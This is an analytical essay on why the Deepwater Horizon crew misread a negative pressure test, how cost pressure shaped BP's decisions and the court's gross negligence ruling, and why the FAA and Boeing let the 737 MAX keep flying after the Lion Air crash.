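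The drill pipe reading was more informative than the kill line reading. The kill line would read zero if the well was sealed, but also if the line itself was blocked. Once the crew had fixed the leak and bled off the pressure, 1,400 psi on the drill pipe could only mean that something was entering the well. Later analysis showed that the reservoir would have produced roughly this pressure with no cement at the bottom of the well.

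### The "bladder effect"

The men noticed the 1,400 psi, and Kaluza and Vidrine discussed it with driller Dewey Revette, assistant driller Stephen Curtis, BP trainee Lee Lambert and Jason Anderson, the Transocean "toolpusher" who supervised the drilling crew. According to the BP men, Anderson put the reading down to a "bladder effect". He said heavy mud in the riser was pressing on the rubber ring, which passed the pressure on to the well below. He told them this happened all the time, and Revette said he had seen it too.

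Vidrine insisted on a second test, this time on the kill line. He said this was because BP's permit specified the kill line, but the Chief Counsel's team suspects that the first result also worried him. He kept asking about the 1,400 psi for so long that the crew found it funny. In the end he and Kaluza accepted Anderson's explanation.

This account comes only from BP employees, and Transocean disputes it. Anderson and Revette died that night. Kaluza and Vidrine declined to speak to the commission's investigators, who had to rely on Lambert's testimony and on notes from BP's interviews. Still, the three accounts agree, and Kaluza defended the theory in writing after the blowout.

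Every industry expert the Chief Counsel's team consulted said that this effect does not exist. Water hardly compresses, so letting out a little of it would have relieved any pressure from the rubber ring. The pressure could not have kept returning unless the ring kept moving or new fluid came in. A squeeze from the ring should also have shown up on the kill line. The theory can sound reasonable at first because rubber flexes and the mud was pressing on the ring.

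### A spacer that may have blocked the line

Crews pump a fluid called a spacer between mud and seawater to keep them from mixing. BP had its spacer made from two leftover batches of material designed to plug cracks in rock. BP would have had to ship the unused material ashore as hazardous waste, but federal rules let companies dump such fluids at sea once they had been through a well. The Chief Counsel's team found no evidence that anyone in the industry had used or tested this kind of spacer before. M-I SWACO, the contractor that mixed it, had warned BP that it could congeal in narrow openings. BP used 454 barrels, though 200 is usually enough.

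At 16 pounds per gallon, the spacer was nearly twice as dense as the seawater pushing it up the well, so some of it could sink back. Spacer below the blowout preventer could lower the kill line reading by its weight or by clogging the line. Weight alone is an unlikely explanation because, by the formula above, it would take about 3,600 feet of spacer to lower the reading by 1,400 psi, which is more than the distance from the end of the drill pipe to the blowout preventer.

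BP's own investigation (2010), as the Chief Counsel's team recounts it, calculated that the crew had at first pushed all the spacer clear of the blowout preventer by 12 feet. Transocean and an independent expert calculated that they had not. All sides agree that some spacer leaked below the preventer during the test and that the crew never pumped it back out. The Chemical Safety Board thinks this spacer probably plugged the kill line. BP raised the possibility that someone had left a valve closed, and the Chief Counsel's team adds that solidified gas could have blocked the line. The crew could have ruled out the spacer by opening the annular preventer, pumping more seawater and starting the test again, which would have taken some time.

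### No procedure, no criterion and no call

The crew had almost nothing in writing to compare the readings with. Their final instructions called for the test but gave no expected pressures, no criterion for passing and no plan for a failure. Kaluza later admitted, "We didn't talk about what if the negative test fails". A BP plan from 12 April had omitted the test, and Kaluza left it out of his briefing to the crew until Harrell told him to add it.

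Neither company had a standard procedure for the test or trained its staff to interpret the results. The federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service, did not require the test. The Chemical Safety Board counted at least six different procedures for it on this rig in less than three years. Both well site leaders later said that a test passed if there was no flow. By that rule, which ignores pressure, the test on the kill line had passed.

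Neither company required anyone to report the result to shore, either. John Guide, who led BP's well team in Houston, said afterward that he would have expected a call about readings like these. The crew had called shore the day before the test about a different problem. Shortly before 9 p.m., Vidrine spoke to Mark Hafle, a BP engineer in Houston who had the rig's data on his screen. Vidrine told him that the crew had had trouble with the test but had resolved it, and there is no evidence that the two men discussed it further.

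This was a simple form of structural secrecy. Nobody hid the 1,400 psi reading, and BP's Houston office was receiving the data in real time, but no one there was assigned to watch it for signs of a leak. The rig's staff also knew little about how difficult the cement job had been. If they had known more, they might have been more suspicious of the cement.

### The last two hours

At 8:02 p.m. the crew opened the annular preventer and began replacing the mud in the riser with seawater. By about 8:50 the fluid in the well was too light to hold back the reservoir, and oil and gas began flowing in, which drillers call a kick. If the crew spots a kick early, they can close the blowout preventer before gas gets past it.

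The most reliable way to spot a kick is to compare the volume of fluid going into the well with the volume coming out. The crew had made that difficult by pumping seawater directly from the ocean, switching the returning mud from tank to tank, and emptying other tanks into the same system. They could have corrected for these changes with arithmetic, but there is no evidence that they did.

The pressure readings still gave several warnings:

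- **9:01.** The drill-pipe pressure should have kept falling as seawater replaced mud, but it began to rise, from 1,250 to 1,350 psi in seven minutes. Nobody seems to have noticed.
- **9:08.** The crew stopped the pumps to check the returning fluid for oil. The pressure should have held steady or fallen, but it rose by about 250 psi in six minutes. Joseph Keith, a contractor who monitored the well data, looked at a camera and saw no flow, although a sensor recorded flow for about a minute longer than normal. The crew then began sending the returning fluid overboard, where it bypassed that sensor and the gas detectors.
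- **9:27.** The drill pipe and the kill line disagreed again, this time at about 2,500 and 800 psi. Revette stopped the pumps to investigate, and the drill-pipe pressure climbed by about 550 psi. A crewman tried to bleed it off, and it climbed by another 600.

Revette and Anderson discussed the last of these calmly. They did not check whether fluid was coming out of the well, and they did not call Vidrine. When they first noticed the pressure difference, gas had not yet reached the riser, and they had at least ten minutes to close the well. But they had spent much of the evening explaining away a similar difference between the same two pipes, which may have made this one less alarming.

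Between 9:40 and 9:43, mud burst onto the drill floor. The crew closed the annular preventer, but gas was already above it, expanding rapidly as it rose. They could have sent the flow overboard, but they sent it to a tank that separates gas from mud, and the flow overwhelmed the tank. The first explosion came at 9:49. Anderson, Revette and Curtis were still trying to control the well and were among the eleven who died. Another 17 people went straight to the hospital, according to the Chemical Safety Board's executive summary (2016).

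The investigators disagree on whether the blowout preventer worked at first. The commission suggested in 2011 that the flow might already have been too strong for the valves the crew closed. The Chemical Safety Board later concluded that the valves sealed the well just before the explosion, and that the gas already in the riser was enough to cause it.

### Two earlier warnings

Some of the same men had been slow to notice a kick, a flow of fluid into the Macondo well, six weeks earlier. On 8 March a crew that included Revette, Curtis and Keith took about half an hour to recognize the kick and close the well. BP sent its Gulf drilling staff a list of lessons, urging them to discuss any change in the warning signs, however subtle. Guide told the well site leaders to "up their game". He later conceded that the extra attention had apparently lasted only until the negative pressure test.

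The other warning came on 23 December 2009 from another Transocean rig, the Sedco 711, in the North Sea. After a successful negative pressure test, its crew were replacing mud with seawater when the valve they had tested failed, and oil and gas came up onto the drill floor. They closed the well in time. Like the Deepwater Horizon's crew, they had set up the pumping so that volumes were hard to track, and had blamed the signs of a kick on other work on the rig. The near miss led to 11.2 days of extra work and cost Transocean more than £5 million.

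Transocean understood what had gone wrong. In an internal presentation, it warned that "tested barriers can fail" and that the successful test had "blinkered" the crew. But it sent its full advisory only to its North Sea rigs, on 14 April 2010, six days before the Macondo blowout. On 5 April, it had posted a shorter version on an internal document system without alerting crews elsewhere, and that version covered only well completion, the stage after drilling. Investigators found no evidence that anyone on the Deepwater Horizon had read it.

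Transocean argues that the Sedco 711 incident was irrelevant to Macondo because it happened at a different stage of work and involved a valve instead of cement. The National Commission calls these differences "largely cosmetic". The Commission is right about the last two hours before the blowout, when the crew might have watched the well more closely if it had distrusted the barrier it had tested. The warning would have been less useful during the test itself, because the Sedco 711's test had passed, and the Deepwater Horizon's crew needed to recognize a failure.

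### Was this normalization of deviance?

Some of the criticism of the crew relies on hindsight. The commission says that the test data "were not ambiguous". The Chemical Safety Board objects that investigators reached such judgments after extensive modeling and knowing the outcome, while the men on the rig did what made sense to them at the time. This defense is fair for the slow rise at 9:01, which looked slight on the screen, but weaker for the 1,400 psi, which the men had noticed and discussed at length. James Dupree, BP's senior vice president for the Gulf, also knew the outcome, but he needed no modeling to see the problem. About three weeks after the blowout, he told congressional staff that 1,400 psi on one pipe and zero on the other was an unsatisfactory result, according to a committee statement quoted in Emptywheel's *BP Fixed a Negative Pressure Test Before the Well Blew* (2010).

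The misread test does not fit Vaughan's cycle well. NASA's managers knew that their seals were eroding and formally accepted the risk, flight after flight, whereas the men on the rig misdiagnosed one reading on one evening and believed that the well was sealed. The Chemical Safety Board sees evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. The commission similarly thinks that the crew assumed the well could not be flowing and kept testing and explaining until they had convinced themselves. In effect, anyone who thought the cement had failed had to prove it.

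Normalization of deviance describes some of the habits around the test better than the test itself, which had no written standard to deviate from. The rig's crew regularly calculated volumes to check for kicks, and checking for flow when the pumps stopped was common practice, yet they seem to have neglected both that evening. BP's engineers changed procedures by email without a formal risk review, and one of its well site leaders said that this was not unusual.

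Anderson's reported remark that the bladder effect happened "all the time" is the best evidence that normalization of deviance played a part. If the remark was true, crews had seen pressure return during earlier tests, explained it away and come to no harm, which is how an anomaly becomes routine. Pressure records from those tests could show whether this had happened. Without them, this explanation depends on three BP employees' memories of what Anderson, who died in the disaster, told them.

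## Did cost and schedule pressure cause the Macondo blowout?

On 9 April 2010, when the crew finished drilling, the Macondo well was 54 days behind schedule and about $60 million over budget. Each additional day with the Deepwater Horizon cost BP roughly $1 million. These figures come from *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014), Judge Carl Barbier's ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana on who was to blame. Two more BP wells were waiting for the rig, and BP could lose its lease on one of them if it did not start drilling there by 16 May.

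BP first told its partners that the well would cost $96.1 million, then asked them for more money three times, bringing the total to $154.5 million, according to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011). John Guide, the well team's leader, gave testimony suggesting that BP judged him partly on his cost cutting. On the day of the blowout, a contractor asked him for an extra cleaning run before the crew installed a piece of equipment. Guide replied, "We will never know if your million dollar flush run was needed."

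### Six disputed decisions

After drilling, BP lined the well with steel pipe called casing. Halliburton, its cement contractor, pumped cement down the casing and up around the outside to seal off the reservoir. Investigators later questioned six choices that BP made during this work and while preparing to leave the well.

| Decision | What it saved | Risk it added | A cause, according to Barbier? |
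|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous casing (a "long string") instead of a shorter liner | $7–10 million | Harder to cement | No |
| Six centralizers instead of 21 | About 10 hours | Channels of mud left in the cement | No |
| No cement bond log | 10–12 hours, plus fees | Bad cement could go unnoticed | Yes |
| Leftover cement, without a successful stability test | Disposal and new cement | Foamed cement could break down | No |
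| Installing a "lock-down sleeve" with this rig, and removing mud before setting the last cement plug | 5.5 days and $2.2 million | Less pressure holding back the oil, with one cement barrier | Not on his list |
| Spacer made from leftover material | Disposal and new spacer | A blocked line during the pressure test | Yes |

The long string may have saved the most money, but it probably did not contribute to the blowout. BP's engineers switched to a liner when computer models suggested that they could not cement a long string reliably, then switched back after an in-house expert corrected the models. Judge Barbier found the choice reasonable. He also found it irrelevant, because the argument for a liner assumed that the oil had come up the outside of the casing, when it had come up the inside.

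Centralizers hold the casing in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it. A Halliburton engineer's simulations predicted channels of mud if BP used only six, so BP flew 15 more to the rig. Guide objected that they would take 10 hours to install and that parts could come loose and jam the casing, and BP went ahead with six. Another BP engineer, Brett Cocales, wrote, "who cares, it's done, end of story, will probably be fine". The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling printed that line at the head of its chapter on the blowout. The next sentence of his email is less damning, since Cocales explained there that he would rather repair bad cement later than get the casing stuck on the way down. That was a sensible comparison, but it depended on someone finding out if the cement was bad.

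BP could have checked the cement with a bond log, an acoustic survey. Its guidelines did not call for one, because mud had returned to the rig as expected during the cement job. Barbier thought a prudent company would have run the log anyway, since BP knew about the missing centralizers and about trouble with a valve near the bottom of the casing. Mark Hafle, BP's senior drilling engineer, told the company's investigators that he had expected a poor cement job. Estimates of the log's cost ranged from under $200,000 to about $530,000. Even with half a day of rig time added, that is less than 2 percent of the overspending. Barbier concluded that BP skipped the log mainly to save time and money, and that it would have shown that the cement was in the wrong place.

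The cement was left over from another well and contained a chemical that breaks up foam, but Halliburton planned to foam it with nitrogen to make it light enough for the fragile rock. Most of Halliburton's tests suggested the mixture was unstable. Halliburton ran them late and did not share every result with BP. The one result BP did receive was a failure or at best inconclusive, and BP went ahead without a better one. Barbier blamed both companies for this but ruled that it had not caused the blowout, because the cement had escaped through a break in the casing and would have failed even if stable. The Bureau's investigators were less certain and listed three likely reasons for the failure, including contamination. The last column of the table therefore depends on one judge's reconstruction.

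### How a saving became a hazard

A lock-down sleeve fastens the casing to the top of the well during production. Companies often have a cheaper rig install it later. In January 2010 a BP team leader, Merrick Kelley, calculated that having the Deepwater Horizon install the sleeve would save $2.2 million, and BP changed its plan.

BP decided to hang 3,000 feet of drill pipe beneath the sleeve to weigh it down. The last cement plug had to go deeper than usual to leave room for the pipe. BP also chose to set the plug in seawater, so the crew had to remove the mud first. A drilling-fluids contractor on the rig testified that crews usually replaced mud down to about 300 feet below the seafloor, but this time they went down to 3,367 feet. By the formula for fluid pressure, the extra depth accounts for about 860 of the 2,350 psi that the well lost when seawater replaced the mud.

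The Bureau found no evidence that BP had assessed the risks of installing the sleeve at this stage. Kelley's calculation was about rig time, and the danger came from later steps in a plan that BP was still rewriting in April. BP also made the saving before most of the overspending, so it was a routine economy rather than an act of desperation.

### Did anyone knowingly trade safety for money?

The National Commission wrote that, "whether purposeful or not", many of the risky decisions had clearly saved the companies significant time and money (quoted in Legal Planet's *Plenty of Blame to Go Around*, 2011), but it stopped short of saying that cost and schedule pressure caused the blowout. It criticized the companies for having no reliable way to make people consider the risks before choosing a cheaper option, not for choosing one as such. Business Insurance (2011) reported that the Bureau's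 investigators likewise found no sign of a formal risk assessment for the critical decisions of the final days.

Commission members said they did not believe individual BP workers had consciously put profit over safety. Facing South's *Spill panel* (2010) objected that it was unclear how they had reached this view, given how often BP's choices saved money and added risk. SEJ's *Chart Pulled from Spill Commission Counsel's Report Belies Conclusions* reported that the commission's staff had charted 11 unnecessary decisions that may have raised the risk, but that the commission's team left the chart out of a public presentation at the last minute.

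William Reilly, the commission's co-chair, said in KUNC's *Panel Spreads Blame for BP Oil Rig Explosion* (2011) that "the fact that there was a pattern" of risky decisions had convinced the commission that the problem was large. But a list of risky decisions compiled after a blowout leaves out the times BP accepted extra cost to be cautious, just as a graph of only the shuttle flights with damaged seals leaves out the flights without damage. BP spent five days strengthening the cracked rock, and it stopped drilling 1,840 feet short of its planned depth because going further would have endangered the well. Some of its riskier choices, such as pumping the cement slowly and using little of it, were attempts to protect the rock.

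The industry's defense relied on an equally poor comparison. Jack Gerard, president of the American Petroleum Institute, told KUNC that the disaster was an exception among more than 42,000 wells drilled in the Gulf over 65 years. Few of those wells can have been much like Macondo. Tony Hayward, BP's chief executive at the time, estimated that the company was drilling about 20 deepwater wells worldwide in April 2010 and rated at most five of them as "higher risk", a group that included Macondo.

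Confusion inside BP is a rival explanation. The company reorganized its engineers in early 2010, and the change seems to have affected decision-making in the weeks before the blowout, according to Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*. Virtually all the decisions that the commission's lawyers thought had raised the risk date from those weeks. Nine BP employees responsible for the well had been in their jobs less than six months. Three days before the blowout, Guide complained to his boss, David Sims, that last-minute changes had left the men on the rig "flying by the seat of our pants", and asked, "What is my authority?" BP witnesses testified that the reorganization had not affected their roles, but Guide's email is hard to reconcile with their testimony. Confusion and cost pressure could also have reinforced each other, since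 a team that plans late has less time to examine a cheaper option.

### The gross negligence ruling

Barbier went further than the commission, ruling in September 2014 that the spill resulted from BP's gross negligence and willful misconduct. He assigned 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 percent to Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton. The gross negligence finding raised the maximum penalty from $1,100 to $4,300 for each barrel spilled.

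BP argued that gross negligence requires someone to know of a risk and proceed with conscious indifference to others' safety. The government argued that an extreme departure from proper care is enough, whatever the person's state of mind. Barbier accepted the government's definition, but he also held that BP's conduct was reckless and therefore also met BP's stricter definition.

Barbier gave two independent grounds, the first of which was the misread pressure test. According to the Bureau, Hafle called Don Vidrine, the BP well site leader on duty, about an hour after the test and questioned the result, but accepted his assurance that the well had passed. Barbier relied on BP's notes of an interview in which Hafle said he had told Vidrine that a proper test could not show pressure on one pipe and none on the other. About 36 minutes then remained before gas passed the blowout preventer. Vidrine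 let the work continue, and Hafle did not check the data on his computer. Neither man testified at the trial.

Under the definition Barbier used, people can be reckless without realizing how great a danger is, if a reasonable person who knew the same facts would have realized it. He therefore did not need to find a motive for the misreading, and he did not attribute it to money.

His second ground was a series of eight negligent acts that he thought together showed "a conscious disregard of known risks". He called three of them profit-driven: skipping the bond log, using the leftover spacer and drilling the last 100 feet of the well. Before that last stretch, the rock had cracked, and all the mud the crew pumped down had leaked into it. The crew had little or no margin left between mud too light to hold back the oil and mud heavy enough to crack the rock again. BP kept drilling to get through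 the whole reservoir. Barbier believed that this left debris in the hole, which damaged the casing and sent the cement to the wrong place. BP's expert, Adam Bourgoyne, replied that drilling had ended safely days before the blowout.

Drilling the last 100 feet fits normalization of deviance better than the pressure test does. In October 2009, after an influx of fluid into the same well, BP had drilled another 100 feet with no margin. Even Bourgoyne agreed that drilling with so little margin that month broke a federal rule. After a second influx, in March 2010, one BP geologist blamed a "we can get away with this" attitude and doubted that the company would learn from it. Two episodes are a short history, but they show BP repeating a risk that had not ended in disaster the first time.

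BP also argued that it should not pay the higher penalties for employees' misconduct unless the company had authorized or approved it, but Barbier rejected this. He later denied BP's request to change his findings or hold a new trial (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2015). But he did not award punitive damages, because binding precedent required the recklessness to come from corporate policy or senior officials, and he found that it had not.

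### A good record on the wrong risk

On the day of the blowout, executives from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on having no injuries that kept anyone off work. Such injuries belong to personal safety, which covers slips, falls and dropped objects, whereas process safety means preventing fires, explosions and blowouts. The Chemical Safety Board's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* draws a parallel with BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005.

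A low injury rate is weak evidence that a rig is safe from blowouts, because injuries and blowouts have different causes. Counting blowouts doesn't help much either, because even a rig with a 1 percent chance of a blowout each year has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one. Companies therefore need to track earlier signs, such as how quickly crews detect an influx of oil or gas. BP and Transocean had received 15 safety awards over the years, but these were based on measures of personal safety, according to EHS Today's *CSB*.

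BP's reactions that spring show the difference. On 10 April a worker on the rig hurt his leg. Guide proposed halting work for a safety discussion, and Sims agreed that "2 first aids and 2 drops in 2 weeks is worth a timeout". Yet after the influx in March, BP studied the geology but never investigated why the crew had been so slow to notice the influx. All but one of the people responsible for detecting it were on duty again when the well blew out.

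Barbier found that BP had a process safety system, that it applied to the rig, and that nobody had shown it to be defective or a cause of the disaster. He also credited Transocean's safety training with helping 115 of the 126 people aboard survive.

### The regulator

The Minerals Management Service had sold BP the lease for about $34 million and was also responsible for policing the drilling. Its rules required companies to maintain a "safe drilling margin" but did not define one. It approved BP's revised plan for leaving the well on 16 April, the day BP submitted it. The Bureau was the same agency, renamed after the spill, so it was partly investigating its own earlier conduct.

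### Pressure without a motive

If rig time and materials had cost nothing, BP would probably have run the bond log, left the sleeve to another rig and mixed a proper spacer. It might still have used six centralizers, because Guide also feared a jam. Cost pressure can better explain why so much depended on the test than why the men misread it, since they spent three hours on it and believed that the well had passed.

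Pressure can have this effect without anyone deciding that money matters more than lives, because it can change which proposals people have to justify. Guide wanted a reason to spend a million dollars on a cleaning run that would have helped the crew install the sleeve. There is no evidence that anyone at BP had asked whether it was safe to save $2.2 million by having that crew install it.

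## Why did the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash?

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with new engines that were expected to burn up to 15 percent less fuel. Boeing was considering a new plane to replace its 737, which dated from 1967. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees he didn't think the company would put new engines on the 737. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing jets for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By August Boeing had announced the re-engined 737 that became the MAX. An industry analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion to develop, compared with $10 billion for a new plane. This account comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the House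 Transportation Committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation.

Updating the 737 also let Boeing promise airlines that pilots of the previous model could switch to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training. In December 2011 the company agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per plane if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The MAX's chief engineer, Michael Teal, called avoiding simulator training a "design objective". In 2013 managers rejected a backup check on the plane's airspeed, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have made simulator training necessary.

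### How MCAS worked

The new engines were larger, and the 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward on the wings. This changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wings lose lift and the plane stalls. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to correct the handling:

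1. A sensor on the side of the fuselage measures the angle of attack.
2. If the angle is too high while the flaps are up and the pilot is flying by hand, MCAS switches on.
3. MCAS tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the plane's nose down.
4. If the pilot brings the nose back up and the sensor still reads high, MCAS pushes it down again.

In March 2016, during flight testing, Teal and the program's general manager approved a stronger version of MCAS that could move the stabilizer further at low speed. Without this change, the MAX would not have met the FAA's requirements for behavior near a stall. Hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Transportation Committee could not establish whether Boeing had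 coordinated the approval and Forkner's request.

The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them. Boeing accepted this because it counted the pilots as the backup. If a false reading caused MCAS to move the stabilizer, pilots already had a procedure for unwanted stabilizer movement, which was to flip two switches that cut the stabilizer's electrical power. A Boeing official later told American Airlines' pilots that the "function and trained pilot are part of the system". Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have brought closer scrutiny. Relying on pilots worked only if they reacted quickly, and the FAA assumed in its guidance that they would do so within four seconds.

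In December 2018, after the first crash, Boeing told the FAA what its safety assessments had left out:

- Boeing had analyzed single and combined failures before the 2016 redesign and did not repeat the analysis afterward.
- Its hazard table still described the earlier version of MCAS.
- Engineers had identified a false sensor reading as a possible failure but had not analyzed it, as a matter of "Engineering judgment".
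- They had judged repeated misfires to be no worse than a single one.
- They had never simulated the loss of one sensor followed by false readings from the other, because they thought it extremely improbable.

Boeing maintained that none of this broke the FAA's rules. Teal told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

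### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

In delegated certification, a regulator lets a manufacturer's employees check compliance on the regulator's behalf. The FAA called these employees at Boeing authorized representatives. Boeing paid them, but in that role they were supposed to represent the FAA.

In June 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. According to the minutes of their meeting, presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to the plan, and it seems to have worked. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general found MCAS was "not an area of emphasis" for the FAA.

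The House Transportation Committee documented four instances in which authorized representatives working on the MAX failed to represent the FAA's interests, though it conceded that not all of the instances violated FAA rules. It also obtained a November 2016 Boeing survey in which more than 520 members of the company's delegated unit took part. Of the representatives who answered, 39 percent said they had perceived undue pressure, most of them more than once, and 29 percent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. When the survey came up at a congressional hearing, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed out that 97 percent understood the process for reporting pressure. That is a weak reply, since people can understand a process and still be afraid to use it. The survey is evidence that undue pressure was a common problem, but its questions were not about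 MCAS in particular, so it does not prove that pressure changed any decision about that system.

FAA offices also failed to share what they knew with each other. Boeing submitted no certification documents about MCAS's increased power, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). The agency's flight-test staff knew about the change anyway, but its key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they did not. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* reports that FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash. This was partly the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA, since each office held only part of the information. It was also partly because Boeing had described MCAS in a way that made it sound less important.

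### Six warnings

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2012 | A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to react to an MCAS misfire in a simulator | Boeing recorded the result but apparently never told the FAA |
| December 2015 | An authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor | Boeing kept the single sensor |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, engineers asked about false readings and repeated activation | Colleagues dismissed the concerns |
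| August 2017 | Boeing learned that an alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most MAXs | It postponed the repair until 2020 |
| June 2018 | A factory manager, Ed Pierson, asked Boeing to halt production | Boeing kept increasing production |
| 28 October 2018 | MCAS misfired on a Lion Air flight | The captain left the most important detail out of the log |

The test pilot described the result of his slow reaction as "catastrophic". Boeing repeated the finding in at least six versions of an internal document on MCAS's requirements between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew of it. The slow reaction was a good reason to test more pilots, because he was a professional working for the manufacturer, though one reaction doesn't show how long a typical pilot would take.

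In June 2016 an engineer asked whether repeated activation of MCAS was a safety issue. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", except that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up with the stabilizer far out of position. That is roughly what happened in both crashes.

The alert was meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because the software tied it to an optional display, it did not work on more than 80 percent of MAXs. Boeing tested the software in 2015 but did not notice the fault. After Boeing discovered it in 2017, an authorized representative accepted a delay in fixing it until 2020. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and by the first crash it had delivered about 200 planes without a working alert. In August 2018, it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. The FAA later explained that its safety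 rules did not require the alert, but that it had to work on every MAX because it was part of the approved design.

Pierson was a senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, near Seattle. On 9 June 2018 he told the head of the 737 program by email that "all my internal warning bells are going off" and that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. He was worried about exhausted workers, missing parts and quality problems. When they met in July, Pierson said that the military would have stopped production. By his account, the program head replied that the military "is not a profit-making organization". After the first crash Pierson wrote to Muilenburg and then to the whole board. The committee found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either crash. His emails are good evidence of production pressure, but in them he did not identify the fault that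 brought the planes down.

The last warning was a near miss. A mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a Lion Air MAX with a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor. On the next flight, the sensor gave false readings that caused MCAS to keep pushing the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be traveling in the cockpit's spare seat, worked out the problem and told the crew to flip the cutoff switches. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded the warning messages in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches or the stabilizer.

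### From the first crash to the second

On the morning of 29 October 2018, a new crew took off from Jakarta in the same plane, as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to keep it up. After 13 minutes the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing sent pilots a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA followed the next day with an emergency directive reminding them how to stop a runaway stabilizer. Neither document named MCAS. The FAA had deleted a mention of it from a draft. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after some of them asked about it.

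On 27 November, Boeing officials met the American Airlines pilots' union and said they expected to finish a software fix in "maybe six weeks-ish". A union representative objected that the Lion Air pilots "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane". The officials answered that the procedure was the same whatever had moved the stabilizer.

Boeing continued to seek minimal training for pilots. On 30 January 2019 it told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manual remained valid, and proposed that pilots need only read about the system. The FAA replied on 1 March that it would evaluate the proposal but might require more training. Meanwhile Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs, bringing the worldwide fleet to 387.

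### An estimate of 15 more crashes

The FAA completed a risk assessment on 3 December 2018, according to FlightGlobal. The agency predicted about 15.4 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS. Gizmodo Australia puts the predicted deaths at 2,920.9.

The FAA assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 planes. It also assumed that 99 of 100 crews would follow its directive and react correctly within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). The House Transportation Committee used a fleet lifespan of 30 years, while Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45.

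| Fleet life | Crashes a year (15.4 ÷ years) | One crash every | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.51 | 1.9 years | 97 |
| 45 years | 0.34 | 2.9 years | 65 |

These averages describe a fleet far larger than the one that existed at the time, and the FAA never planned to leave MCAS unfixed for decades. It expected a fix by July 2019. A rough calculation gives the risk in the meantime:

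- 4,800 planes × 30 years = 144,000 plane-years
- 144,000 ÷ 15.4 = one crash per 9,350 plane-years
- 400 planes × 7 months = about 233 plane-years before the fix
- 233 ÷ 9,350 = 2.5 percent, or a 1 in 40 chance of another crash

With a 45-year life, the chance falls to about 1 in 60, which makes it easier to see how someone could have thought the wait tolerable. The risk was still very high by the standards of modern aviation. The FAA told Congress in *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) that US airlines had lost one passenger in an accident in the previous ten years, in more than 90 million flights.

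The result also depended heavily on how often pilots were assumed to fail. If 1 crew in 100 fails to handle an MCAS misfire, 15.4 crashes correspond to about 1,540 misfires. If 1 crew in 10 fails, the same number of misfires would cause 154 crashes, and the chance of a crash before July 2019 would rise from 2.5 percent to about 22 percent.

There was already reason to doubt that 99 percent of crews could cope with an MCAS misfire. MCAS had misfired on two consecutive Lion Air flights. One crew had crashed, and the other had recovered with a third pilot's help. If the 99 percent figure were right, at least one of two crews would fail only about 2 percent of the time. This calculation somewhat overstates the case against the figure, because investigators were looking at those flights only because one had crashed, and neither crew had seen the FAA's directive. The 2012 simulator result also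 cast doubt on the figure, but there is no evidence that Boeing had shared that result with the FAA.

### Why the FAA waited

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later confirmed to the committee's staff that the agency had decided the changes to MCAS could wait. He gave much the same reason as Boeing: "Pilots are part of the system." When the staff asked, he said the single sensor, the missing risk assessment and the alerts that did not work had not alarmed him. In February 2019 he and his colleagues had described the Lion Air crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off". He also told the staff he was unfamiliar with the details of the 15-crash estimate. The FAA would not tell the committee which of its senior officials had known about it.

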